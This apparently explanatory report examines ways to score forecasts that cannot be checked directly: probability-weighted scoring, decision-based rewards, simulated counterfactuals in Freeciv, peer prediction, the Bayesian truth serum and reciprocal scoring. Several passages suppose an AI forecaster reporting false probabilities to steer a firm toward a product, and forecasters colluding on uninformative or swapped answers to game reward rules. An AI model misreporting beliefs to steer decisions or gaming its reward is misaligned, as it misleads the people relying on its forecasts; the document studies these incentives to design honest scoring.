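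As with the weighting for selective resolution, the division cancels the chance of being scored. The forecaster therefore expects the same total as if every option were tried and scored, and it gains nothing by influencing the choice.

The table uses the earlier example of the firm with two products. In the last two columns, the firm launches the product with the higher forecast 95% of the time and the other one 5% of the time.

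| Report for A and B | Expected score, always launching the favourite | Expected score at 95/5, undivided | Expected score at 95/5, divided by the chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.25 (honest) | −0.250 | −0.247 | −0.438 |
| 0.20 and 0.25 | −0.188 | −0.195 | −0.528 |

Randomising alone barely changes the incentive to lie, and the honest report scores best only with the division. Lying about A now lowers the average score by 0.09 points, because the rare launches of A carry much more weight.

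Chen and colleagues also prove that a decision-maker can give experts a strict incentive to be honest only if every option has some chance of being chosen. Suppose two experts disagree only about an option that will never be chosen. One thinks it would have a 0.1 probability of success, and the other thinks 0.9. Any given report has the same expected score for both experts, because their disagreement never affects the score. No scoring rule can therefore give both of them a strict incentive to report their true beliefs.

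Encouraging honest forecasts this way has drawbacks. If the firm launches an option 5% of the time, it has to multiply that option's score by 20, so a Brier score that normally lies between −1 and 0 can reach −20. The firm also launches the worse product in one decision out of 20, which in this example loses it one success in every 80 decisions on average. Cutting the chance to 1% would reduce the loss to one success in 400 decisions but raise the multiplier to 100.

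Chen and colleagues show how a budget limits the choice. Suppose the firm has $20,000 to spend, and the most it could owe its experts for any option is $1,000 before dividing by that option's chance of being chosen. Each option then needs at least a 5% chance. With two options, the firm can give its favourite up to 95%. With more than twenty, the minimum chances add up to more than 100%, so no scheme fits the budget.

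Dividing by the chance also removes confounding if the scorer knows the chances. In the epidemic example, suppose governments drew lots, with a 90% chance of a mandate in a severe epidemic and a 10% chance in a mild one. The scorer would divide the scores of mandate forecasts by 0.9 after a severe epidemic and by 0.1 after a mild one. Severe and mild epidemics would then carry equal weight, and the best forecasts would be 48,000 deaths with a mandate and 60,000 without. Real governments don't announce these chances, so the scorer would have to estimate them, and Boeken and colleagues say it is unclear whether an unbiased estimate of the required weights exists.

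The bigger obstacle is that decision makers may not follow the lottery. Chen and colleagues describe a manager who asks experts which of two software developers is more likely to finish a project on time, and must then hire by a lottery that could pick the slower one. They admit that this "is simply not credible behavior". If the experts expect the manager to ignore the lottery and hire the favourite, they again have an incentive to lie. Randomising seems feasible for a company that makes thousands of small, reversible decisions, but it is hard to imagine a government choosing its policy in a severe epidemic by lot.

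### Paying for good advice instead

A decision-maker who only wants to know what to do can reward the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out. Suppose the firm gives its AI system 1 point if the launched product succeeds and 0 if it fails. The system expects 0.5 points if the firm launches A and 0.25 if it launches B, so it no longer has an incentive to steer the firm towards B. The firm does not need to randomise its decision. Chen and colleagues prove that a decision-maker can use this method to get an honest recommendation from a single expert for a broad class of preferences, including a preference for the highest expected value.

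However, the reported probabilities may be uninformative. Reports of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B lead to the same launch as the honest 0.5 and 0.25, and so earn the same reward. Boeken and colleagues partly fix this by adding a strictly proper score for the chosen option, small enough that it can't outweigh the difference between the options. Here that difference is 0.25, so the firm could add 0.2 × [1 − (*p* − *y*)²], where *p* is the forecast for the launched product and *y* is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The system then expects a reward of 0.65 if it reports honestly, 0.62 if it exaggerates A's chances to 0.9, and 0.41 if it gets B launched.

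This method requires a known minimum gap between the options. If the best two might differ by only 0.01, the added score must be smaller than that, so the forecaster has hardly any reason to get the probability right. The forecast for B also remains unscored, so the forecaster can report any value for B that leaves A ahead.

Scoring recommendations is easier when the decision doesn't affect the outcome. If a farmer asks whether to irrigate tomorrow, the weather will show which advice was better whether or not the farmer takes it. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) scores recommendations this way, by the value each would have produced given what happened. This doesn't work for the two products, because launching A doesn't show how B would have sold.

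Hudson's alternative is to make two forecasters compete, giving each one its own score minus the other's. Suppose both believe that A has a 0.5 chance and B a 0.25 chance, but one reports 0.2 for A to trick the firm into launching B. If the firm launches B, both get zero because both forecast 0.25 for it, so the trick gains nothing. If the firm launches A anyway, the forecaster who reported 0.2 loses 0.09 points on average. This argument assumes that the two have the same information. A forecaster who knows much more than its rival about one option can still gain by steering the firm towards it, as the solar expert did.

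### Forecasts that change what they predict

A public forecast can affect events in ways that no single decision-maker controls. Boeken and colleagues examine when such a forecast can be correct and when a score can reward it for being correct.

In one of their examples, the authorities impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. A forecast above 50% then guarantees no outbreak, and a forecast of 50% or less guarantees one, so no number is right. A pair of conditional forecasts avoids the paradox, because "there will be an outbreak without distancing and none with it" is true whatever the authorities do.

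This works because the forecast affects the outbreak only through the decision named in the condition. If people also stayed home because they had read the forecast, the chance of an outbreak without distancing would depend on the forecast. Boeken and colleagues prove that, if we know only which things can influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the condition blocks every route from the forecast to the outcome.

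They separate two ways in which a conditional forecast can be correct:

- It is *observationally correct* if it gives the right probabilities for every option that has some chance of being taken once the forecast is out.
- It is *counterfactually correct* if it gives the right probabilities for the options that then have no chance of being taken.

The dishonest forecast of 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B is observationally correct, since the firm launches B and B does have a 0.25 chance, but it is counterfactually wrong about A. The system's record would show perfect calibration on launched products, even though its forecasts had led the firm to reject the better product every time.

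Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules such as Brier's can't guarantee even observational correctness if nobody restricts how forecasts lead to decisions. For example, the decision might favour an easy-to-predict option only when the forecaster makes a particular false claim about that option. The false claim worsens the forecaster's score a little, but the easier question improves it by more. Their proof also covers decisions in which every option has a positive chance, which fits the undivided column in the table above.

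Their remedy is to stop rewarding the forecaster for easy questions. The scorer needs to penalise only the (*p* − *q*)² part of the expected Brier score, which measures the error in the forecast. It doesn't know *q*, but it can estimate the error if the same forecast applies to at least two independent outcomes. If the event happened in a fraction *f* of *n* cases, the estimate is

(*f* − *p*)² − *f*(1 − *f*)/(*n* − 1)

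The subtracted term removes the part of the gap due to luck. Suppose the firm launches product B in 21 similar cities and it succeeds in seven. For a forecast of 0.25, the estimated squared error is 0.0069 − 0.0111 = −0.004. A true squared error can't be negative, but an estimate that is right on average must sometimes fall below zero.

Under this penalty, an honest forecaster expects zero whichever product the firm launches, so it has no reason to steer the choice. But a forecaster that tells the lie about A also expects zero if the lie leads the firm to launch B, so honesty about A is only as good as lying. The method also needs repeated outcomes under the same forecast. A firm can get these by launching a product in 21 cities, but a one-time event, such as the United States adopting its first national carbon tax, provides only one.

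### Rerunning history in a simulator

None of these methods can score a forecast about a condition that has already failed. The probability of observing that condition is zero, so the scorer can't divide by it, and there is no outcome from which to estimate an error. The remaining option is to forecast events in a world that the scorer can run twice, once with the condition and once without it.

*Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, set out to test ways of judging what would have happened if someone had acted differently. Organisations base most of the lessons they draw from their failures on such judgements. For example, analysts might conclude that double-checking an assumption would have prevented a mistake. Nobody can rerun history to check this, so the programme had hundreds of people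 predict outcomes in complex simulations. It is good evidence that counterfactual forecasts can be scored in a simulation. IARPA says that FOCUS also improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but its summary gives no accuracy figures and doesn't say which techniques worked, so it provides little evidence about how to improve these forecasts.

*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) applies the idea to language models using Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations found cities, develop technology and fight each other. A model reads a report on the game at turn 60 and forecasts events between turns 90 and 270, such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities. To score a counterfactual forecast, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing, run the altered copy, and compare the forecast with what happens in it.

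Changing the saved game directly also avoids confounding. In ordinary games, the civilisations that become republics may be the ones that were already doing well, so comparing them with the rest would be weak evidence of a republic's effects. Lee and colleagues instead switch a civilisation's government to a republic in one test and add 500 gold to its treasury in another.

All nine models in these tests had a positive average "intervention gain", ranging from 0.029 to 0.057 for the change of government and from 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. The researchers also checked whether Claude Opus 4.5 was reacting only to the conditional wording. Its Brier penalty was almost the same with a condition that changed nothing (0.165) as with no condition (0.169), but it rose to 0.360 when the condition was the switch to a republic. So the model responds to the intervention itself. But always answering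 50% would give a lower penalty, 0.25, so this check is no evidence that the model can predict the intervention's effects.

The models had trouble forecasting the game even when nobody intervened. On yes-or-no questions, their average penalty rose from 0.205 at 30 turns ahead to 0.264 at 210 turns, which is slightly worse than always answering 50%. They answered questions about the current state of the game almost perfectly, so they could evidently interpret the reports.

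A simulator could still be useful for training. The developer can run every option, so it doesn't need to randomise decisions or multiply scores by 20. Lee and colleagues also suggest running the same starting position many times with different random numbers and scoring forecasts against how often the event happens. That frequency would directly estimate *q*, and a model could be rewarded within minutes for a forecast about the distant future of the game.

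It is much less clear whether a model trained this way would give better advice about the real world. Across 30 models, the ranking on Freeciv questions correlated at 0.43 with the ranking on ForecastBench's real-world dataset questions. It correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.48, with a general index of AI capability, so the agreement may only reflect that stronger models do better at most things. Both correlations also come from forecasts without interventions. Lee and colleagues describe their interventions as demonstrations and warn that skill against Freeciv's rule-based opponents may not transfer to adaptive, human-like ones.

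A more realistic simulator would help only as far as its causes and effects match the real ones. In Freeciv, the effect of becoming a republic follows from rules that programmers wrote, so the altered game correctly shows what would have happened in Freeciv. A simulation of Britain staying in the European Union would also produce an outcome to score forecasts against, but that outcome would depend on the designers' assumptions about trade, migration and investment, which are what people disagree about when they ask how Britain would have fared. A model trained on the simulated outcomes would learn to predict what the simulator's designers believe.

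## How can comparing answers reward honesty?

A scorer with no real or simulated outcome to check against can still ask several forecasters the same question and compare their answers. If two witnesses who have never met both describe a green van with a broken headlight, they probably both saw one. The scorer can use this kind of evidence by making each forecaster's reward depend on what the others say. Some ways of doing this make honesty the best strategy as long as the others are honest too, but the most obvious way, rewarding forecasters for agreeing, does not.

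### Why paying for agreement fails

Output agreement rewards two people whenever their answers match. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish built a computer game on this idea in 2004. As Lehmann describes it, two players saw the same picture and earned a reward if they typed the same label, which gave AI researchers a cheap supply of labelled images. But a player who recognises an Iberian lynx has a better chance of matching by typing just "lynx", because the other player probably can't identify the species.

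In forecasting, the unusual answer may be the one the scorer most needs to hear. Suppose everyone knows that a certain kind of event happens 10% of the time. This is their common prior, the probability they all start from. Each forecaster also has a signal, which is the private evidence it holds before it answers, and the signal points to the right answer 80% of the time. Real events produce a "yes" signal in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% of all cases, and false alarms produce one in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%. A forecaster with a "yes" signal should therefore give the event a chance of 8/26, or 31%. The chance that a peer also has a "yes" signal is

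0.31 × 0.8 + 0.69 × 0.2 = 0.38

If the peer is honest, a forecaster with a "yes" signal will match it 38% of the time by answering "yes" and 62% of the time by answering "no", so it does best to hide its evidence and answer "no". A forecaster with a "no" signal also does best to answer "no", so everyone gives the same answer and the scorer learns nothing.

### Scoring the prediction that an answer implies

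On a site such as eBay, a buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to be satisfied. If the site paid reviewers for agreeing with each other, it would discourage that buyer from complaining. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, propose a remedy they call peer prediction.

Their method treats each answer as a prediction about a peer. The forecaster says only "yes" or "no". The scorer knows the prior and the accuracy of the signals, so it can calculate the probability that the peer says "yes" given that answer. It then scores this probability with a strictly proper rule (the Brier score in the table), using the peer's actual answer in place of the outcome. In the example, "yes" implies a 38% chance that the peer says "yes", and "no" implies a 22% chance.

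| Answer | Score if the peer says yes | Score if the peer says no | Expected score with a "yes" signal | Expected score with a "no" signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes (implies 0.38) | −0.379 | −0.148 | −0.237 | −0.198 |
| No (implies 0.22) | −0.614 | −0.047 | −0.265 | −0.169 |

A forecaster with a "yes" signal still expects its peer to say "no". But answering "yes" now means predicting a 38% chance that the peer says "yes", which is what the forecaster believes, rather than predicting a match.

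The method can also pay forecasters to examine the evidence. A forecaster who examines it and reports honestly expects a score of −0.187, while one who skips it and always answers "no" expects −0.194. If examining the evidence costs $1, the scorer has to pay about $136 per Brier point to make it worthwhile. Miller and colleagues prove that scaling up the scores far enough will always cover a fixed cost, provided the other raters examine the evidence and report honestly.

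The scorer does need to know what the forecaster would predict about its peer's answer. Suppose the scorer assumes that such events happen 10% of the time, but the forecaster thinks they happen half the time. After a "no" signal, this forecaster gives its peer a 32% chance of saying "yes". That is closer to the 38% the scorer would assign after a "yes" report than to the 22% it would assign after a "no", so the forecaster's best answer is "yes", the opposite of what its evidence suggests. Miller and colleagues suggest letting people report their prior beliefs separately, before they see the product they are rating. Lehmann notes that people in publicly available datasets often have very different priors, so this problem may matter a lot in practice.

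Knowledge about the peer causes a similar problem. Miller and colleagues describe an economist on a grant panel who can guess how the computer scientists will react to a proposal. If her peer is one of them, the guess helps her predict the peer's answer, and she may report their likely view instead of her own. In the extreme case, a yes-man has his own opinion of a business plan and a good idea of what his boss thinks. No scoring rule based on the boss's answer can fully separate his opinion from his guess about the boss's.

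### Paying for shared information

A scorer with many similar questions doesn't need to know the prior, because it can estimate from the answers how often forecasters would match by chance.

One version rewards agreement on the same question and subtracts agreement across different questions. In the 10% example, a forecaster that sees a "yes" signal and answers "yes" will match its peer's answer to that question 38% of the time. It will match the peer's answer to a different question only 26% of the time, the overall rate at which honest forecasters say "yes", so the difference is +12 percentage points. If it answers "no" instead, it will match 62% of the time on the same question and 74% on a different one, a difference of −12 points. The forecaster therefore scores higher by answering honestly, whereas output agreement rewarded it for lying.

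Another version rewards mutual information, which measures how much one forecaster's answers reveal about another's. Suppose two forecasters answer 1,000 questions, half of which have the true answer "yes". Each forecaster's signal is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Both are right on 64% of the questions and both are wrong on 4%, so honest answers match 68% of the time. On average, both say "yes" to 340 questions, both say "no" to 340, and they disagree on 320, with each forecaster saying "yes" to half of those.

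If their answers were unrelated, each of the four combinations would come up 250 times. The scorer rewards each pair of answers with the logarithm, to base 2, of how common that combination is compared with chance:

- a match earns log₂(340/250) = 0.444
- a mismatch earns log₂(160/250) = −0.644

The average is 0.68 × 0.444 − 0.32 × 0.644 ≈ 0.096 bits. One bit is the information in a fair coin flip, so one forecaster's answer removes only about a tenth of the uncertainty about the other's, even though both signals are right 80% of the time.

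*Eliciting Expertise without Verification* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2018) builds on a result from information theory. If a forecaster alters its answers using only its own signal and chance, the altered answers can't share more information with a peer's answers than the originals did. For example, a forecaster that reverses one answer in ten at random will match its peer 64.4% of the time instead of 68%, and its average reward will fall from 0.096 bits to 0.061. A forecaster that always answers "yes" gets no reward, because a constant answer gives no information about its peer's answers.

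In the test of human forecasts described earlier, Wang and colleagues tried surrogate scoring, proxy scoring and three other peer-prediction scores for picking out the best forecasters. Several of these were many-question rules. All five improved the combined forecasts, with no statistically significant difference between them. The scorer evidently has some freedom in choosing the formula, at least when nobody is trying to game it.

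### When shallow evidence agrees best

Mutual information rewards whatever forecasters have in common, which may not be the truth. Kong and Schoenebeck illustrate this with an example in which students mark each other's essays. Half the essays are long, half are well written and half are good. Markers judge length correctly every time, writing 90% of the time and quality 70% of the time. The table shows what two markers would earn for judging the same thing.

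| What both markers judge | How often they agree | Shared information |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 100% | 1 bit |
| Writing | 82% | 0.32 bits |
| Quality | 58% | 0.019 bits |

Two students who look only at length would earn about 50 times as much as two who read carefully for quality, even though length is unrelated to quality in this example. If only one student reads carefully, that student would do even worse, because their marks would be unrelated to everyone else's.

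Forecasters could do the same thing with features of the question. If they all answer "yes" when a question has an even number of words and "no" otherwise, their answers will always match and about half will be "yes", so they will score close to one bit per question without considering any evidence. A more realistic risk is that they all repeat the majority view in newspaper articles about a subject. Language models trained on similar text may well share such shallow evidence, and copies of one model probably share even more.

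Kong and Schoenebeck's solution assumes that better-informed people know what less-informed people will say. A student who has read an essay carefully can usually guess what mark someone would give it after a quick look at the grammar. They ask the student for these shallow judgements as well as the student's real one, and reward the deeper judgement more. The scorer must either know which judgements are deeper or learn this from a large number of tasks. That seems feasible for essays, but it is much harder to tell which of two arguments about the economy in 2100 is deeper.

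### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, works with a single question and a prior that the scorer doesn't know. Each respondent answers the question and also predicts what share of respondents will give each answer. The score has two parts:

- The *information score* is log₂(actual share ÷ predicted share) for the answer the respondent gave. The predicted share is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions, which comes from averaging their logarithms.
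- The *prediction score* adds up actual share × log₂(respondent's predicted share ÷ actual share) over all the possible answers.

The total is the information score plus *α* times the prediction score, where *α* is a positive number that the scorer chooses.

Suppose 30% of respondents answer "yes", and everyone had predicted 20%. The information score for "yes" is log₂(0.30/0.20) = 0.585. The other 70% answered "no", which everyone had predicted at 80%, so their information score is log₂(0.70/0.80) = −0.193. Everyone's prediction score is

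0.3 × log₂(0.2/0.3) + 0.7 × log₂(0.8/0.7) = −0.041

A respondent who predicted 30% would have earned the maximum prediction score, which is zero. If *α* is 1, the total score is 0.544 for each person who said "yes" and −0.233 for each who said "no". The minority scores higher because its answer was more common than people expected.

The prediction score makes honest predictions the best strategy because it is a logarithmic score with the crowd's answers as the outcome. The information score rewards honest answers because people with different evidence make different predictions about the crowd.

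In the 10% example, a respondent with a "yes" signal expects 38% of the crowd to say "yes", and one with a "no" signal expects 22%. The crowd's average prediction must lie between these two figures, so someone with a "yes" signal expects "yes" to be more common than the crowd predicts, and "no" to be less common. In a large, honest crowd, this respondent's expected information score is 0.18 bits for answering "yes" and −0.45 bits for answering "no". A respondent with a "no" signal has the opposite expectation and does better by answering "no".

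The original rule needs a large crowd, but how large depends on a prior the scorer doesn't know. Witkowski and Parkes (2012), in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations*, found a version for yes-or-no questions that works with as few as three people, say Ann, Bob and Carol. To score Ann's answer, the scorer takes Bob's prediction of how likely someone is to say "yes", raises it if Ann said "yes" or lowers it if she said "no", and scores the adjusted prediction against Carol's answer.

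If Bob has a "no" signal, he predicts 22%, and the scorer changes this to 43% if Ann says "yes" or 0% if she says "no". If Ann has a "yes" signal, her signal cancels Bob's, and Carol has a 26% chance of saying "yes". That is closer to 43% than to 0%, so Ann should say "yes". If Ann also has a "no" signal, Carol's chance falls to 20%, which is closer to 0%, so Ann should say "no". Witkowski and Parkes use the Brier score because the number closer to the true chance always gets the better score on average. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2013) extended the approach to questions with more than two answers.

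The same two questions can also help a scorer decide which answer to believe. Kong and Schoenebeck ask which US state is closest to Africa. Most people guess Florida, but the answer is Maine. Suppose 30% say Maine and predict that 20% of people will agree with them, while the other 70% say Florida and predict that 10% will say Maine. The average prediction for Maine is 13%, well below the actual 30%, so Maine is the "surprisingly popular" answer. Maine beats its prediction because the people who know the answer expect most others to get it wrong, and the people who guess Florida hardly expect anyone to answer differently.

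Prelec, Seung and McCoy published this rule in 2017. MIT's *bayesian truth serum* page lists projects that apply the truth serum to chess, medical diagnosis and political forecasting. Kong and Schoenebeck cite work by Riley that found cases where the surprisingly popular answer is better than the majority's and cases where it is worse. Wang and colleagues found that some methods, including a version for probability forecasts, were good on some datasets but unreliable across all 14.

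### What the theorems promise

Under peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum, honesty provably gives a respondent the highest expected score if everyone else is honest. Everyone being honest is therefore a Nash equilibrium, which means nobody gains by being the only one to change strategy. A strictly proper score based on the real outcome gives a stronger guarantee, because it makes honesty best whatever anyone else does.

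The proofs also depend on assumptions about the respondents. Peer prediction assumes that they share a prior and that the scorer knows it. The Bayesian truth serum still assumes a shared prior, and its original version also needs a large crowd. The many-question rules need a supply of similar questions. In all of them, one person's evidence has to help predict another's, and the standard models assume that it does so only because both reflect the truth. That last assumption fails when respondents read the same newspapers or were trained on the same text.

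Other equilibria can also exist. Using the scores in the peer-prediction table, if everyone answers "no" regardless of their evidence, each forecaster scores −0.047. A forecaster that switched to "yes" would score −0.148, so nobody has a reason to switch. This equilibrium is uninformative, meaning that the answers are unrelated to the evidence, yet forecasters score much higher in it than the −0.187 they average by being honest.

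People do find these equilibria. Lehmann describes an experiment in which Gao and colleagues paid online workers by peer prediction over many rounds. The workers soon settled on dishonest answers that paid more, while a control group on a fixed payment was more honest. The experiment made gaming unusually easy, since the workers saw what each combination of answers would pay and could learn from repeated play. Honest answers also took no effort, which favours a fixed payment. Even so, the result is a bad sign for using peer prediction in reinforcement learning, which also rewards answers over many rounds.

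Scorers can choose rules that give uninformative answers lower scores than honest ones. If everyone always gives the same answer, they score zero under both of the many-question rules above, while honest forecasters score 0.18 or 0.096 in the example with an even prior. But if examining the evidence takes more effort than the 0.096 bits are worth to a forecaster, always answering "yes" is still the better choice.

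With the Bayesian truth serum, *α* determines whether an honest crowd outscores one in which everyone gives the same answer. A crowd's average total score is always (1 − *α*) times its average information score. If everyone gives the same answer and predicts that everyone will, both parts of the score are zero. An honest crowd with varied evidence has a positive average information score, so its average total score is above zero if *α* is less than 1, zero if *α* is 1, and below zero if *α* is greater than 1.

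Miller and colleagues offer a different defence against collusion, in which the scorer can make each rater pay for another rater's score so that the payments add up to zero. The raters then can't all gain by colluding, but honest raters also gain nothing on average. Srinivasan and colleagues note that newer rules for single questions typically pay people for improving on what their peers said, though these rules can be impractical with large groups.

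### When everyone swaps yes and no

A group of forecasters could also all swap their answers, saying "yes" when their evidence points to "no" and "no" when it points to "yes". Their answers would contain as much information as honest ones, but with the labels reversed. In the example with an even prior, they would still match 68% of the time and earn 0.096 bits. Under the mutual-information rule, even a single forecaster could swap without lowering its score. It would match its peers only 32% of the time, but the scorer counts how often each combination of answers occurs, so a 68% mismatch rate earns as much as a 68% match rate.

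No rule that uses only the answers can reward honesty more than swapping in this case. Honest answers to 1,000 such questions look just like swapped answers to 1,000 questions whose true answers are reversed, so the rule must reward both equally. The Bayesian truth serum has the same problem. Its formula treats all labels alike, so people's scores don't change if they swap both their answers and their predictions.

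The scorer can break the tie between honest and swapped answers if it knows something about the truth. When events happen 10% of the time, honest forecasters say "yes" 26% of the time and swapped ones say "yes" 74% of the time. Under peer prediction, which uses this base rate, swapping isn't an equilibrium. A forecaster with a "yes" signal who expects its peer to swap would score −0.29 on average for answering honestly and −0.40 for swapping too. A scorer that doesn't know the base rate could include a few questions with known answers, though this shows only how forecasters behave on those questions.

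Forecasters who already answer in plain English have little reason to start swapping every label. Swapping therefore seems less of a danger than uninformative answers, which take less effort and also score well under some rules.

### What happened when people faced these rules

Most experiments on the Bayesian truth serum don't show whether people respond to its incentives, because the formula is so hard to explain that researchers usually just tell people that honest answers will earn the most. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and finds that it makes answers more accurate. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people who were asked how much of their earnings they would give to charity said 77% on average. Those who had to hand over the money gave 44%, and those who were told that honest answers would earn more said 47%.

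This is fairly good evidence that people become more honest when they believe a rule rewards honesty. It is weak evidence about the rule itself, and that belief can be false, since honesty is only best if the others are honest and the assumptions hold. Another of Weaver and Prelec's experiments, which tested whether people claimed to recognise made-up names, provides better evidence. The researchers told these participants nothing about honesty but showed them their scores after each question. The participants claimed to recognise fewer made-up names as the survey went on.

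There is even less evidence about distant events. Lehmann reviews a 2020 study by Mandal and colleagues that tried to test peer prediction for long-term forecasting. Every group had a larger average error than random guessing would produce, and the study's method had little to do with long-term forecasts.

### An honest signal is not a probability

Under all these rules, forecasters report what their evidence suggests, but a decision-maker usually wants the probability of the event. In the 10% example, an honest forecaster with a "yes" signal answers "yes" but believes the event has only a 31% chance. If the scorer asked "Do you think it will happen?", the honest answer would be "no" whichever signal the forecaster had, so the answers would carry no information. The scorer has to ask instead whether the evidence makes the event more or less likely than usual.

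A scorer can turn honest signals into a probability if it knows the prior and the signals' accuracy. With a prior of 10%, one "yes" implies 31%, two imply 64% and three imply 88%, assuming that the forecasters make independent mistakes. If the scorer wrongly believes that the prior is 50%, the same three answers imply 98%, which is too high even if every forecaster is honest.

Asking for probabilities instead of "yes" and "no" doesn't solve this by itself, because under the mutual-information rule a probability is just another label. A model that says 0.9 whenever it believes 0.6, and 0.1 whenever it believes 0.4, gets exactly the same score as one that states its beliefs, because a peer's answers are related to both sets of labels in the same way. The rule gives the model no reason to be calibrated.

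Miller and colleagues warn against replacing signals with probabilities in their method. Two raters may both report 0.6, one from a strong prior and weak evidence, the other from a weak prior and strong evidence. The scorer couldn't recover the evidence from that number, so it couldn't use that evidence to score anyone else. Miller and colleagues do, however, show how to elicit a rough rating, such as one to five stars, when a product can only be good or bad. They leave open whether this works in more complicated cases.

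A developer can check a model's calibration on questions about next month and hope that it carries over to questions about 2100. For those later questions, the developer would have to rely on somebody's judgement of the prior and of how accurate the evidence is.

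## Can forecasters be scored against one another's probabilities?

Peer prediction and the Bayesian truth serum can reward an honest "yes" or "no", but a decision-maker usually wants a probability. A scorer can ask for one and compare it with other people's probabilities for the same event. Choosing whose probabilities to use is difficult, because scoring people against an ordinary crowd rewards them for sharing its biases. One proposal uses a separate panel of forecasters with strong records, and another uses the last person to report in a market, who has seen everyone else's answers.

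### Two panels that predict each other

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose the panel method in the preprint *Reciprocal Scoring*. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, splits them into two panels that can't communicate, and pays each person more the closer their forecast is to the other panel's median. The organiser can pay as soon as both panels finish, so the method works even if nobody learns the answer. If the reward falls with the squared distance, forecasters maximise their expected reward by reporting the average value they expect for the other panel's median.

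Forecasters who are rewarded for matching one another can do so without doing any work. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They can answer 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a large prize only if all three give the same answer. Agreeing on any of these numbers is an equilibrium, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. The organiser can't reject the low-effort answers without knowing that 500 million is the best estimate.

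Now suppose that Anna always does the modelling, and that Bob and Charlie know at least one of the three does. Answers of 0 and 100 million can no longer win, because they won't match Anna's. If Bob and Charlie also expect everyone who does the modelling to reach the same number, they can win only by doing it themselves. Karger and colleagues conclude that 500 million is the only equilibrium left, which is slightly too strong. If Bob expects Charlie to answer 100 million, no answer can win Bob the prize, so he has no reason to do the modelling, and Charlie may reason the same way about Bob.

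A single diligent forecaster also has much less influence under the median-based rule that Karger and colleagues recommend in practice. If eleven members of a panel say 100 million and Anna says 500 million, the median is 100 million, so the best report for anyone on the other panel is also 100 million. At least seven of the twelve would have to do the modelling to raise the median to 500 million. The method therefore needs panels in which most people are diligent and everyone knows it, which is why Karger and colleagues use superforecasters.

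A larger prize can encourage more work. In a model by Karger and colleagues, each forecaster chooses how much effort to spend on evidence, and the variance of its error is 1 divided by that effort. If each unit of effort costs 1, and the forecaster loses *W* times its squared error, where *W* combines the prize with how much the forecaster cares about the truth, then the best amount of effort is √*W*. Quadrupling *W* therefore doubles the effort and halves the variance. But this assumes that individual errors are independent and cancel out in the panel's average. If everyone makes the same error, the average contains it too, and nobody loses prize money for it.

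### Evidence that the other panel lacks

A forecaster may know something that the other panel doesn't. Take the earlier example of an event with a prior of 10% and signals that are right 80% of the time. A forecaster with a "yes" signal believes the chance is 31%, and one with a "no" signal believes it is 2.7%. Suppose the members of a large rival panel don't share their evidence and each report what they believe. Their median will be 31% if the event is going to happen and 2.7% if it isn't. A forecaster with a "yes" signal therefore expects an average median of

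0.31 × 0.31 + 0.69 × 0.027 ≈ 0.11

and does best to report 11% instead of 31%.

If the rival panel pools its evidence, its members will be almost certain of the right answer, and their median will be close to 1 or 0. The same forecaster then expects the median to average 0.31, so reporting honestly is best.

Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share information freely. In their example, a forecaster has read an untranslated article in an uncommon language, and each member of the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same information. A team of 50 will miss it only 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). But on average only five of the 50 will find it, too few to move the median unless they tell and convince the others.

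The rule also rewards people for anticipating the other panel's biases, and two friends on opposite panels can agree on a number. Karger and colleagues suggest keeping the panels anonymous, monitoring how people reason, and using more than two panels. According to Astral Codex Ten, these measures might not stop a dedicated cheater, but people can in theory cheat in any tournament.

### A test on questions with answers

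In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the idea on ten questions that would resolve within a month. The questions covered figures for June 30, such as the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. The final sample had 1,284 people recruited online. For each question, participants gave a best guess (a figure they thought equally likely to be too high or too low) and four other percentiles to show how uncertain they were.

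Karger and colleagues randomly assigned participants to three groups. One group, the Brier condition, competed for $100 prizes by trying to match the real outcomes. Another competed for the same prizes by trying to match 17 superforecasters. The control group entered a lottery for $100 whatever they answered. In the table, zero is the control group's average error, and lower numbers are better.

| Group | People | Median error, best guess | Median error, all five percentiles | Median minutes spent |
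|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 |
| Brier scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 |
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 |

People who tried to match the superforecasters (reciprocal scoring) did about as well on best guesses as people who tried to match reality (Brier scoring), and both groups beat the control group. The difference looks smaller in the average errors, which were −0.12 for reciprocal scoring, −0.18 for Brier scoring and 0 for the control group, but a few extreme answers can dominate these averages.

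The reciprocal group did slightly worse across all five percentiles, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.03). But this measure adds up the squared distance from each percentile to the outcome, which rewards people for understating their uncertainty. If a forecaster thinks the temperature is equally likely to be 70 or 80 degrees, an honest 5th percentile is 70, which has an expected squared error of 50, but reporting 75 would reduce that error to 25. The Brier group's typical range was narrower than the reciprocal group's on eight of the ten questions and the same width on the other two, so its advantage may come partly from narrower ranges rather than better judgement.

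The bigger limitation is that the superforecasters, whose forecasts the reciprocal group was trying to predict, were themselves scored against real outcomes. Karger and colleagues offered them prizes for the best Brier scores. Lehmann argues that this makes the experiment closer to proxy scoring than to two panels predicting each other. Participants in the reciprocal group may have assumed that the superforecasters knew much more than they themselves did, which would have given them an unusually strong reason to be accurate.

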